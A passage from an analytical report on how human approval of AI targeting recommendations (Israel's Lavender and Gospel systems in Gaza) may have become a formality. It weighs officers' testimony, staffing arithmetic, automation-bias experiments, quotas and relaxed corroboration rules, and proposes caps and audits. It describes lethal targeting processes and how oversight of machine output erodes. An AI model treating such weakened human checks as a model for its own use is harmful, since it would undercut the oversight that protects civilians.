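The same article also contains contrary testimony. A soldier told her that in some cases poorly trained troops in the Gaza division attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions. Another person said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male, which matches what Abraham's sources had said eight months earlier. One of her sources said they cut the checking in half at the start of the war (the army had relaxed its corroboration rule). The source thought this was acceptable in wartime, but added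 that "they sometimes cut all the work".

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) nevertheless call the early reports of seconds-long reviews "likely incorrect" in a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?*, a paper about an experiment with American military cadets. They cite only Dwoskin's investigation and say the wider controversy is beyond the paper's scope.

Dwoskin's article supports part of this. If some analysts spent minutes or hours on a recommendation, then approval in seconds was not universal, though many retellings of the Lavender story suggest it was. But the article gives no reason to doubt B.'s account of his own work. Dwoskin does not discuss his 20 seconds, and two of her sources describe checks as cursory as his, or no checks at all.

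Kahn and colleagues offer another explanation, that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels human commanders accepted. Abraham's officers similarly describe an army that measured a 10% error rate, accepted it and moved the threshold up and down. A commander who accepts that error rate may well also order a 20-second check, so both this explanation and B.'s account can be true.

The two investigations may also describe different places and weeks. Dwoskin's range comes from the target centre, while her cases without corroboration come from the Gaza division. Abraham does not identify B.'s unit. B. said that officers checked more carefully at first and relied on the system later, so the same officer could have taken several minutes over a name in one week and 20 seconds in another.

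Dwoskin also cites former senior officials who said that intelligence reports to senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human analyst. One of them doubted that even the person who prepared the report knew. The three-person procedure is a weaker safeguard if the third person can't tell which findings came from software and need closer checking.

### Could 300 people have checked 37,000 names?

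The numbers do not support the explanation that checks took 20 seconds because the army had too many names and too few people. Dwoskin doesn't give the shift pattern, but assuming the 300 soldiers worked in three shifts, with 100 on duty at any time, they would have had 2,400 person-hours a day.

| Review time per name | Person-hours for 37,000 names | Time needed with 100 people on duty |
|---|---|---|
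| 20 seconds | 206 | About 2 hours |
| 3 minutes | 1,850 | About 18½ hours |
| 30 minutes | 18,500 | About 8 days |
| 5 hours | 185,000 | 77 days |

The centre could have reviewed every name on the list for three minutes each in less than a day, or for half an hour each in about a week. Even if staff had spent nine-tenths of their time on other work, the three-minute reviews would have taken less than eight days. The five-hour review was the only one the centre could not have given everyone on the list.

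B.'s figures support the same conclusion. If "dozens" of targets a day meant 60, his checks took 20 minutes of his shift. At three minutes each, they would have taken three hours, a significant but feasible amount of time.

The army could also review everyone it attacked without reviewing everyone on the list. It said it had struck 15,000 targets of all kinds in the first 35 days of the war. Ben Daniel (2026) repeats this figure in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*. With 100 people on duty around the clock, the army would have had 84,000 person-hours over those 35 days, or 5.6 hours for each target struck. Some of those targets were in the military's files before the war, and others had nothing to do with Lavender, so even more time could have been available for each new name.

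Staff numbers alone therefore do not explain 20-second checks. But this calculation is incomplete, because the same people also had to vet the Gospel's suggestions, and Dwoskin says only that many of the analysts did vetting. Nobody has reported whether the target centre handled all of Lavender's names or whether other units checked some of them. The list's length changed with the threshold, so the 37,000 names may never have been a queue that people worked through in full. A careful review also needs somebody who understands Arabic and can interpret the underlying intelligence, and far fewer than 300 of the soldiers may have had those skills.

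Timing is the most serious omission. Analysts can decide days ahead whether a man belongs to Hamas, but they can't know in advance who will be carrying his phone at the time of the strike. According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes happened because someone else had the target's phone. The most useful check therefore had to be made shortly before the strike. Abraham's sources said that the attacks usually came at night, when families were at home, so many of these checks would have been needed within the same few hours. A centre with enough staff hours over the week could still have had too few during those hours.

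The voice check would miss that a militant's brother was using his phone, no matter when the officer made the check. A longer review of the evidence, at any time, might at least have caught cases where someone merely shared a name and nickname with a militant, which the officers also listed among the software's mistakes.

### What later testimony adds

New evidence from 2025 and 2026 is more about the killing of civilians than about review times. An Associated Press investigation published in Fortune (2025) found that the military's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI rose in March 2024 to nearly 200 times its level just before the October 2023 attack. That figure measures how heavily the military used the technology, not how carefully people checked the results.

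The largest new body of testimony is in *NAZA*, a documentary named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, which premiered in Venice in September 2026. Abraham and Szor (2026), in *‘NAZA’*, describe interviewing 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, on Tel Aviv rooftops over three years. The directors had already published some of the testimony in earlier reports, so the 24 soldiers can't simply be added to the six officers of 2024. The military disputes the film's allegations, according to i24NEWS's *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA* (2026).

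One officer in the film describes a different failure from B.'s. He says he cleared bombings in hundreds of cases when he knew a family was at home, because he could hear a television, a prayer or a crying baby. If this is true, he had the information he needed about the people in the house, and more time to review it would not have changed his answer, because he understood that "the objective is to destroy". The directors also say that in many cases the intended target was not in the house, which better checking could have caught.

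No court or official inquiry appears to have published findings on Lavender's review times by early December 2026. Sebastian Ben Daniel treats approval "in seconds" as settled fact in a November article in +972 Magazine, but the article is commentary, and B. remains the only identifiable source for the number.

### What is established and what only logs could show

The Israeli military and its critics agree that it used both tools in Gaza and that a person had to approve the targets, so the cells were formally in the loop. There is also strong evidence that Lavender gave people scores. Abraham's officers and three of Dwoskin's sources describe the scoring independently of the military's terminology, although the military still calls Lavender a database.

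Fewer people attest to the thin checks. Several of Abraham's sources and one of Dwoskin's describe the male-only check, one soldier describes attacks with no corroboration, and only B. says how long a check took. Their accounts are somewhat credible because they describe their own part in killing civilians and gain little by speaking. Dwoskin notes that describing military technology without government approval is a crime in Israel, so they take a risk by speaking and stay anonymous. Because they are anonymous, outsiders can't check where they worked or whether Dwoskin's source on the male-only check had already spoken to Abraham. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that nobody can fully judge the reported claims unless the military opens its systems to inspection.

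Each officer saw only part of the work, so interviews are unlikely to show how many of the 37,000 names officers reviewed for 20 seconds and how many for an hour. The military's logs could show this if they record when reviewers opened each file, whether they looked at the intelligence behind the score, and how often they rejected a name.

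## Do people defer to machine advice in experiments?

People often defer to machine advice, but the rate depends heavily on how easily they can check it. In one experiment, wrong advice changed American cadets' answers in about 8% of cases. In another, people reversed their own judgment more than half the time when a robot disagreed with them at random. Israeli military personnel, however, trusted a machine less than a human analyst. Unlike anyone investigating Lavender, experimenters know which recommendations are wrong.

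### Two kinds of error

Automation bias can lead people to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or to miss a problem that the machine did not flag (an error of omission). *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment with software that warns about unsafe prescriptions, found both kinds of error. It also found that people made far fewer prescribing errors when the alerts were correct, so switching the software off would also have caused harm.

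Doctors make these errors at work as well as in laboratories. *Black Box Warning*, a medical article about AI advice, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases. Some patients received unnecessary drugs as a result.

To measure errors of commission, researchers need to know what a person thought before seeing the advice. Otherwise they can't distinguish someone the machine misled from someone who would have been wrong anyway. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, describes the usual solution, which is to count the cases in which a person starts with the right answer and gives it up for the machine's wrong one. Most of the military experiments use this method, although a targeting officer rarely gets to answer before seeing the advice.

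### Why an accurate machine can be harder to check

Lyell and Coiera reviewed experiments on automation bias in *Automation bias and verification complexity* (2017). They reported, in a passage that Kahn and colleagues quote, that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

A likely reason is that checking an accurate machine seldom turns up an error. Suppose a check takes three minutes and always exposes a wrong recommendation. If the machine is wrong 10% of the time, an officer spends half an hour on checks for each error she finds. If it is wrong 1% of the time, she spends five hours. After a few weeks of finding almost nothing, she may well start to check less carefully.

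The more accurate machine can still be the safer one. These invented figures show how many wrong recommendations get through out of 1,000:

| Situation | Wrong recommendations | Share the reviewers catch | Wrong ones approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre machine, alert reviewers | 100 | 60% | 40 |
| Good machine, inattentive reviewers | 10 | 10% | 9 |
| The good machine deteriorates, reviewers still inattentive | 100 | 10% | 90 |

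If the enemy changes its habits and the software's error rate rises back to 10%, reviewers who have stopped checking will approve more than twice as many wrong targets as they did with the mediocre machine (last row).

The evidence for this is narrower than people sometimes suggest. The review compared constant accuracy with varying accuracy, so predictability may do as much harm as accuracy. Lyell and Coiera also found the literature fragmented, with few studies that tested automation bias against a control condition. They found that the bias also appeared in single tasks, typically diagnoses that were hard to verify, contrary to the common belief that it appears only when people juggle several tasks.

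### Cadets, civilians and enemy aircraft

The most detailed test of military trainees is an experiment by Kahn and colleagues. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, classified pictures of aircraft as friendly or enemy by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university and done the same task in a nine-country survey in 2022.

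Participants began with five untimed practice rounds and learned after each whether they had been right. They then completed ten scored rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. After answering, they usually saw advice from an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in training.

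The main analysis covers AI advice in the five easier rounds, where a participant could check the picture against a guide.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 20 | 143 |
| As a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Adjusted share of rounds with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |

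The two sets of percentages differ because they have different denominators. The 3.9% includes rounds in which the AI was right, when nobody could have followed wrong advice. The 8.3% covers only rounds in which the AI was wrong, and is adjusted for age, sex, practice score, experience with AI and attitudes towards it. The 8.3% is the better guide to what happens when a machine is wrong.

That figure understates the effect of wrong advice, because some participants had already given the same wrong answer. If first answers were as accurate as they were during practice, wrong advice overturned roughly 11% of the cadets' correct answers and about a third of the civilians'.

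The civilians' practice score of 52% also complicates the comparison. With two possible answers, that is barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have little reason to stick with their answers. The cadets' advantage remains after adjusting for practice scores, but the groups differed in other ways. The cadets were volunteers earning a little course credit, and they took the test three years later, when AI was far more familiar. Military training may explain their caution, as the paper suggests, but the experiment cannot separate its effect from those of the other differences.

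Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers told them the adviser had been through extensive testing as when they were told it was still in training. It hardly mattered whether the adviser was a person or a machine. The comparable civilians paid almost no attention to the description.

The paper also reports a high rate of algorithm aversion, with cadets rejecting correct AI advice in 44.4% of their rounds and civilians in 45.1%. These figures are probably misleading. The paper says that it counted only rounds in which the advice contradicted the first answer, but its totals don't match that description. The 236 cadets had 1,180 easier rounds and received AI advice in about 44% of all rounds, so they would have received it in roughly 520 of the easier ones. The analysis covers 516 rounds, almost exactly that number, so it must include rounds in which the advice agreed with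 the cadet. A cadet who was right, received matching AI advice and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. The figures therefore don't show how often people refuse help they need.

People sometimes reject machine advice. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, did not accept the identification.

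### A little knowledge of AI

The civilians came from a larger study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. People changed their answers in 23% of the advised rounds.

The study's best-known finding is that people with some knowledge and experience of AI switched their answers most often, in 25% of the rounds with AI advice, compared with about 20% for those with the least and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this peak as overconfidence among people who know enough to be impressed by AI but not enough to know its limits.

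The curve, though, counts every switch of answer, whether it corrected a mistake or introduced one. A more useful result comes from people who had done badly in practice, in the cases where advice either corrected an error or caused one. The share of corrections rose from around 50% for people with little AI background to nearly 70% for those with the most, so knowledge of AI seems to have helped weak performers tell good advice from bad.

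### A robot's advice on whether to kill

People deferred far more in the experiments reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants played drone operators, after a reminder that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol on each image marking enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to remember which symbol it had carried. After a robot agreed or disagreed with their answer, they answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile.

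In the first experiment, 135 people saw a life-size or projected robot, and in the second, 423 people saw one of three virtual robots online. The robot told participants that it could make mistakes, but not that its opinions were random. It disagreed with them in half the rounds, whether or not they were right.

| When the robot disagreed | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed the identification | 58.3% | 67.3% |
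| Reversed the decision on firing | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy before the advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the advice | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's manner made little difference, which is relevant to targeting software because it has no face. People changed their minds in 65.1% of disagreements with a machine that showed its verdict in a text box, compared with 67.9% for a talking humanoid with facial expressions.

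Once the symbols had gone, the participants had nothing to check the robot's opinion against, so deferring to it was not simply careless. A person who thinks she is right 60% of the time should switch to an adviser she believes is right 80% of the time. In the second experiment, people rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Their mistake was to believe this without evidence, and they couldn't find out whether it was true because nobody told them how they were doing.

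This probably explains much of the difference from the cadets, who could check the aircraft against a guide. An Australian study, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), is consistent with this. Participants decided whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without AI labels on the objects in view. The labels had no significant effect in simple scenes, where people felt confident about what they could see. A targeting officer who can't see the evidence behind a rating is more like the robot's partners than like the participants in the Australian study.

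Participants in the drone game also remained reluctant to kill. They were less willing to reverse an identification of civilians than one of enemies. The robot's advice could still persuade them to attack civilians, but they were more easily persuaded not to attack.

### When soldiers trust the machine less

*Black Box Warfare* (Journal of Conflict Resolution, July 2026) comes closest to real targeting work. The researchers built a replica of a military's targeting decision-support system. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel and "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion".

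*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study that Shereshevsky helped conduct. Participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from software, especially if many civilians might die. The difference disappeared when participants were given more detailed information. Shereshevsky says the study found no evidence of automation bias, but calls it "a single study with clear limitations".

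The result is evidence against the assumption that soldiers will believe a machine over a colleague. It is weaker evidence about nominal approval, because a gap between approval rates for human and machine recommendations doesn't show whether a person can tell right recommendations from wrong ones. An officer who approves 95% of the strikes that people propose and 85% of those that software proposes is averse to the software by this measure, but she may still be approving most of its wrong recommendations.

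Months of working together may not make a machine more persuasive than a person. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 American cadets spend three months in command exercises with a robot or human adviser. The cadets then faced a hypothetical choice between saving soldiers and saving civilians. After the adviser urged them to minimise total deaths, 20 of the 41 with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. When the adviser then argued for protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again.

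The choice had no correct answer, so this is evidence of persuasion rather than automation bias. No group answered repeatedly without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. Still, the second change suggests that an officer's decision may depend on which argument she heard last.

### Would a targeting officer defer more?

People probably do defer to machine advice in experiments. In the aircraft and robot experiments, people formed their own view before seeing the machine's advice, whereas B., the Israeli officer who described the 20-second checks, started with a name that Lavender had already marked.

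Participants in these experiments also saw only ten or 12 cases, and the machine's advice was wrong about half the time. An officer who reviews 60 targets a day sees 300 in a five-day week, and a machine with a 10% error rate is right about 270 of them. If steady accuracy dulls attention, she should become less vigilant in a way that ten or 12 cases can't reproduce. None of these experiments tested reviewers through a long shift or gave them a quota to meet.

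It is also unclear how much time pressure increases deference. In the nine-country study, people switched about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds also hid more of the aircraft and always came last. *Stuck on Suggestions* notes that studies disagree about time pressure, perhaps because its effect depends on the task.

Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the aircraft experiment also could not measure errors of omission, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice.

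Trained analysts who care about the result may, however, defer to machine advice less than paid online workers do. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs, and all four studies that found no bias were of this kind.

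But expertise doesn't always prevent deference. The clinicians who accepted wrong heart readings were experts too, and an analyst's expertise helps only if she has time to use it. On balance, the experiments show that people often defer to a machine's advice when they can't check it, and that trained people with a usable reference can mostly avoid this, but they don't provide an error rate for a targeting cell.

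### What reduces deference, and what it costs

The best-supported remedy is to make people decide before they see the advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI models that check code, summarises research on people and reports that this reduces over-reliance. But participants in the drone game decided first, and most still deferred to the machine. Deciding first seems to help mainly when people have evidence to base their decision on.

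Targeting poses a further difficulty because the software chooses which people the analyst looks at. Even if the screen hides a man's rating, the analyst knows the software flagged him. To hide the recommendation properly, the targeting cell would have to mix in files the software had not flagged.

This would slow review considerably. The cell of 20 people facing a thousand recommendations an hour has 72 seconds for each. If each recommendation first needs three minutes of independent judgment, the cell can handle 400 an hour. If half the files are unflagged, it gets through 200 recommendations an hour, a fifth of the original number.

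Forced checks, such as a screen that blocks approval until the officer has opened the intelligence file, take less time. An extra 30 seconds on each of a thousand recommendations adds up to a little over eight hours. *Check the box!*, a study of AI advice in hiring, found that how thoroughly people verified the advice affected the quality of their decisions. But an officer can open a file without reading it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* concluded that the remedies tried so far, including those aimed at verification, had achieved little.

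*Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations sometimes increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the machine's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. An officer can check an explanation that gives the time and place of a particular call and links to the recording, but not one that only attributes a man's score of 87 to his "communication pattern". Explanations that make officers more willing to accept a machine's recommendations, as in the Israeli result, are an improvement only if the recommendations are right.

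Training takes time before the shift rather than during each decision, which makes it attractive to a busy cell. The cadets' results are encouraging, though no experiment here assigned people to training at random. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that people's first experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later. An officer who sees the software make several convincing mistakes in the first week may therefore check it more carefully than one who sees it get everything right.

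## How do quotas, tempo and staffing make approval a formality?

An officer can know how the software goes wrong and still approve almost everything it recommends if her superiors judge her by how many targets she produces and nobody tracks her mistakes. The usual explanation for how approval becomes a formality has four steps: software produces many more recommendations, the number of reviewers barely grows, leaders judge units by output, and somebody relaxes the checking rules to keep up. Israeli soldiers and officials have described all four, although the evidence that there were too few reviewers is weaker than the evidence that commanders wanted more targets.

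### The demand for targets

The Israeli government announced a targeting directorate in 2019. In earlier conflicts the air force had run out of targets within weeks, according to RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI*. Yossi Sariel, who took command of the signals intelligence division, Unit 8200, in 2021, wrote a book under a pen name that described a "human bottleneck" both in finding targets and in deciding whether to approve them, Abraham reports. Sariel also wrote that the decision to attack would remain human. It is hard to remove the bottleneck while keeping the decision human, because approvers can stop slowing the process only by working much faster or checking much less.

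The best-known production figures come from Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, who said in an interview that output had risen from 50 targets a year to 100 a day during the 2021 war in Gaza. That 730-fold increase may overstate the software's effect. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* quotes him as saying only that "there were times" when the military created 50 a year, so 50 may have been a low point. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the military, told AFCEA, an American association for military communications, that the Gospel provides about 200 targets in seven to ten days, while 20 to 30 officers would need around 300 days. That would make the software 30 to 43 times as fast. Neither man said how many of these targets were correct.

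Even 100 new targets a day would not have kept up with the bombing that began in October 2023. The figures in +972's investigation, from November of that year, give these rates:

| War in Gaza | Targets struck | Days | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | About 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| 2023, first 35 days | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

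If the software added 100 targets a day and the air force struck 429, the target bank (the military's database of vetted targets) would have shrunk by 329 a day. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley et al., 2024), a New York Times investigation, cites 11 officers and officials who said the air force used up much of the bank within days.

Lavender had marked tens of thousands of people, and one of Abraham's sources said there were always another 36,000 waiting. But the army ran short of people who had a high enough rating and whom it could also locate. Officers were under pressure to turn names into targets, which is a stronger reason to approve a doubtful name than a long queue would be.

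The military may have lacked the right skills more than it lacked people, since the target centre had enough staff to spend a few minutes on every name. Unit 8200 had cut Arabic specialists and removed several leaders it considered resistant to AI, according to Dwoskin's investigation in the NZ Herald. By October 2023, 60% of its staff worked in engineering and technology, twice the share of a decade earlier. An internal audit also found that some of the software for processing Arabic misinterpreted important slang. Engineers can make the software produce more names, but checking those names requires people who know Arabic well enough to recognise, for example, when a suspicious conversation about watermelons, a code word for bombs, is actually about fruit.

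### Was there a quota?

+972 Magazine's 2023 and 2024 reports describe pressure to produce targets, but no formal quota. A source who had worked in the targeting directorate told the magazine that staff worked from a checklist, had no time to examine a target in depth and were "judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". B., the officer who described the 20-second checks, told Abraham that superiors constantly demanded more targets and "really shouted at us".

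Some officers acted without an order. One told Abraham that he once added about 1,200 people to the system that tracked targets to their homes, because the number of attacks had fallen. He said that in hindsight the decision seemed serious, and that senior officers did not make such decisions.

The closest evidence of a quota is in a New York Times article by Kingsley and his colleagues. Five officers told them that many intelligence officers were "encouraged to propose a certain number of targets each day". The article gives no number, written order or penalty for falling short. The pressure varied between units. Some elite units had more time to find a few senior commanders, while most units, particularly those in infantry divisions preparing to invade, had very little time to build much longer lists of junior militants.

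An order of 8 October 2023 allowed strikes to endanger a total of up to 500 civilians a day. Military officials described this as a cap on the number of strikes, but Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point, told the Times that mid-ranking officers might read it as a quota they had to reach. The military dropped the limit two days later, which let officers approve as many strikes as they believed were legal.

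Rewards for output predate this war. Haaretz, an Israeli newspaper, reported in 2019 that soldiers in the new directorate felt pressure to skip in-depth checks and that the most productive teams earned days off. *How Israel is 'bombing Gaza blind' with old intelligence* (Trew, 2020) quotes an air force intelligence member who said that researchers were rewarded for new targets and saw rechecking old ones as a hassle. The rules required two new sources for any target past its use-by date, but he said some targets went unchecked for more than a year because there were too few researchers for the number of targets.

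### Why careful reviewers fall behind

A daily number of approved targets penalises the reviewers who reject the most. In an invented example, ten analysts have 80 working hours a day between them, and their superiors expect 100 approved targets:

average time per review = total working time × (1 − share rejected) ÷ approved targets expected

If the analysts approve everything, they have 48 minutes for each recommendation. If they reject 20%, they must review 125 to find 100 they can approve, which leaves 38 minutes for each. If they reject half, they have 24 minutes. The analysts therefore have less time for each recommendation when the software makes more bad ones.

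Superiors also notice a missed target more easily than a wrong approval. They can see an empty slot in the strike plan the same day, but a wrongly approved strike may kill the people who could have shown that it was wrong. Eleven officers told the Times that the Israeli military rarely tried to count the civilians killed, even when it reviewed its strikes.

On 16 November 2023 a strike aimed at a tunnel hit a house on the edge of Gaza City where 52 members of the Malaka family were sheltering. Two surviving brothers counted at least 42 dead. The phone network was down, so the first reports emerged three days later, and most of the victims never entered the official toll because their bodies remained under the rubble. The military's usual formula would have estimated that only a handful of people were inside. Without a count afterwards, the officers who relied on the formula could not learn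 how wrong it was.

By December 2024, the military was known to have dismissed only two officers over the air campaign, after a drone strike killed foreign aid workers, a mistake that was hard to overlook. It said a panel was investigating hundreds of other strikes.

Several layers of approval can fail to make up for one careless reviewer if each person assumes that somebody else has done the checking. The air force member who spoke to Trew said that military lawyers asked the targeting team whether a strike would be proportionate, and the team usually said yes. The lawyers did not investigate how the team had reached that answer.

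This problem does not depend on AI. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, having mistaken it for a military supply office. The official American account, in Nautilus Institute's *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (2015), attributes the bombing to a flawed method of locating the office and databases that did not contain the embassy's correct address. Nobody reviewing the target caught either mistake. John Hamre, then deputy defense secretary, told Congress that reviewers did not usually question a target's location because they assumed someone had already established it. At the same hearing, CIA director Tenet refused to blame "stretched resources or time pressures" (*DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*, 1999).

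Three reviewers who rely on one another can catch fewer wrong targets than one careful reviewer. If the careful reviewer catches 60% of wrong targets, 40 in 100 get through. If each of the three catches only 20% because they rely on the others, 51 get through, even if their mistakes are independent. If all three consult the same faulty database, they may let many more through.

### From two pieces of evidence to none

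Before the war, Israeli officers needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to validate a prediction from Lavender. Two people familiar with the work told Dwoskin that the military cut this to one at the start of the war. Another source told her that later "they sometimes cut all the work".

How many more wrong names each cut in corroboration lets through depends on how often the evidence is misleading. In a hypothetical list of 1,000 names, 100 are wrong, and a single piece of corroboration wrongly supports each of those 100 a fifth of the time. If two pieces are required, four wrong names pass on average. If one is required, 20 pass, and if none is required, all 100 do. The figure of four assumes that the two pieces can't fail for the same reason. A call record and a location from the same phone don't meet that condition, because both would mislead an officer if someone else was carrying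 the phone.

Cutting the requirement from two pieces to one seems to have been a decision, since it changed a rule for everyone. It is less clear whether the last piece was also dropped by decision. At least eight officers told the Times that verification varied between units. Some units confirmed a man as a militant only if they overheard him talking about his role in Hamas's military wing, but three officers said that in others a listing in Lavender was enough. The military denies that this was its policy and says superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone. If so, some units had drifted away from the rule, but Abraham's sources say the army authorised the practice.

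The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "the normalization of deviance" for that kind of drift in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after a rubber seal failed. Engineers had seen damage to the seals on earlier flights. Each time the shuttle came home safely, the damage seemed more acceptable, until people inside NASA no longer saw it as a departure from the standard. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, argued in 1997 that pressure to produce more with less effort moves everyday work towards the limits of safety, often without anyone deciding to take a larger risk.

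Neither studied targeting, but the comparison is useful because feedback in a targeting cell is even weaker. NASA could inspect the seals after a flight, but an officer who skips a check and hears nothing afterwards may conclude that the check was unnecessary, whether or not the target was correct. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns of a similar process among governments, predicting but not measuring a standard of civilian protection that "drifts downward" as states accept less human judgment.

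Approval can still be a formality when it is repeated. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* (2020) investigated an Israeli strike in November 2019 that killed nine members of one family, five of them children. The military had marked their two homes as a target months earlier, and said that professionals had validated it again a few days before the attack. It later admitted that it had wrongly classified a civilian complex "with some military activity" as a military compound. Human Rights Watch argues that aerial surveillance should have shown that families lived there. If the officers who revalidated the target mainly confirmed that the old file was in order, their approval added no new evidence.

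### If commanders accept the risk

Commanders may have loosened checks knowing that this would cause more mistakes, because they thought the war justified it. At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, hours after the Hamas-led attack began, the military leadership allowed mid-ranking officers to strike even the lowest-ranking fighters and to endanger up to 20 civilians in each strike. A senior officer told the Times that the leadership believed Israel faced an existential threat. Zach Campbell, a surveillance researcher at Human Rights Watch, told +972 Magazine that the use of the targeting systems came down to "human decisions".

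If that is right, retraining the reviewers would do little. An analyst who got better at spotting wrong names would still be allowed to skip the evidence, and if she rejected more names, her superiors could lower the rating threshold to replace them. Much depended on orders, and later events show that commanders could tighten them in the middle of a war. From 5 November 2023, the leadership required special permission to endanger more than ten civilians in strikes on junior militants who posed no immediate threat, and by late January nearly all such deadly strikes needed it. Bombing also slowed, from nearly 15,000 munitions a month in October and November to fewer than 2,500 a month between February and May. These changes concerned civilian deaths and ammunition rather than the checking of names.

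However, the defence that commanders made a deliberate choice holds only if somebody measured the risk they were accepting. The army's 10% error estimate for Lavender did not cover the lower threshold that officers used on slow days. If commanders received no new estimate, they accepted a risk of unknown size.

Policy is also unlikely to fully explain the reported hurried reviews, which RUSI attributes to a likely mix of automation bias, pressure to approve large numbers of targets, and analyst fatigue. Training and shorter shifts could help with bias and fatigue but would not reduce the pressure to approve targets. That pressure may not be unique to Israel. Noah Sylvia, a researcher at RUSI, said in The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) that commanders in the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began in February 2026, faced "greater pressure to create targets more quickly".

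### Caps, corroboration and measures of quality

The most direct remedy is to cap the number of recommendations each reviewer may handle. If a military required an average of 30 minutes per review and kept reviewers busy for no more than 70% of an eight-hour shift, each could handle 11 a day. If only 50 of the 300 soldiers in the Israeli target centre were qualified, they could still have reviewed 550 targets a day, more than the 429 that the air force struck. A cap might restrict commanders less than they fear, although it would be a serious constraint if most reviews had to happen in the same few hours of the night.

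A cap creates time for checking but doesn't ensure that anyone uses it. Commanders might also meet the cap by giving the checking to people without the necessary skills, or avoid new reviews by attacking old targets. An air force member told Trew that when the military ran out of targets in 2014, its orders were to "simply keep dropping bombs". The cap would need an accompanying rule that no strike goes ahead on an expired file.

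Corroboration rules offer better protection if a unit can't waive them. Software could refuse to pass a target to the commander until an analyst has attached two sources that don't come from the same phone or database. An Israeli intelligence officer said in a research interview that the Gospel already blocks targets without two independent sources, but that users can lower the score at which a candidate is considered worth investigating. Blocking targets this way might have stopped the Gaza division from attacking people based on Lavender's output alone, but it would not have stopped the high command from cutting the requirement from two pieces of information to one. To prevent that, the rule would need to make any waiver temporary and require a named senior officer to sign it, preferably one who is not responsible for the number of strikes.

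Leaders could also credit analysts for every sound decision, including rejections, so that careful reviewers would no longer fall behind for finding mistakes. Rewarding rejections whether or not they were sound would be a mistake, because analysts could then earn credit by rejecting names at random. A separate team with no production goal could re-examine a random sample of approved targets each week and investigate who died in a sample of strikes. Commanders would then see a current error rate beside the number of targets.

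No published trial appears to have tested these remedies in a working targeting cell, so the case for them rests on how they would change incentives. Timing may matter as much as design. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, argues that Western militaries can't keep their present form of oversight at machine speed and should redesign it, and that governments should agree which judgments stay human before the systems are fully integrated. The Israeli order of 7 October came within hours of the attack, when few officers were likely to argue for slower approvals. A government that wants its checking rules to stay in force when a war starts has to decide beforehand who may suspend them and for how long.

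## What does alert fatigue in hospitals show about weapon supervision?

Doctors override most of the computer warnings they receive about their prescriptions, often within seconds. Many overrides are correct, but the habit can also make them miss warnings that matter. An overloaded targeting officer may do the opposite and approve too many targets. Both may be choosing whatever lets the work continue. Hospitals have measured this behavior far more openly than armed forces have.

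### How a drug warning works

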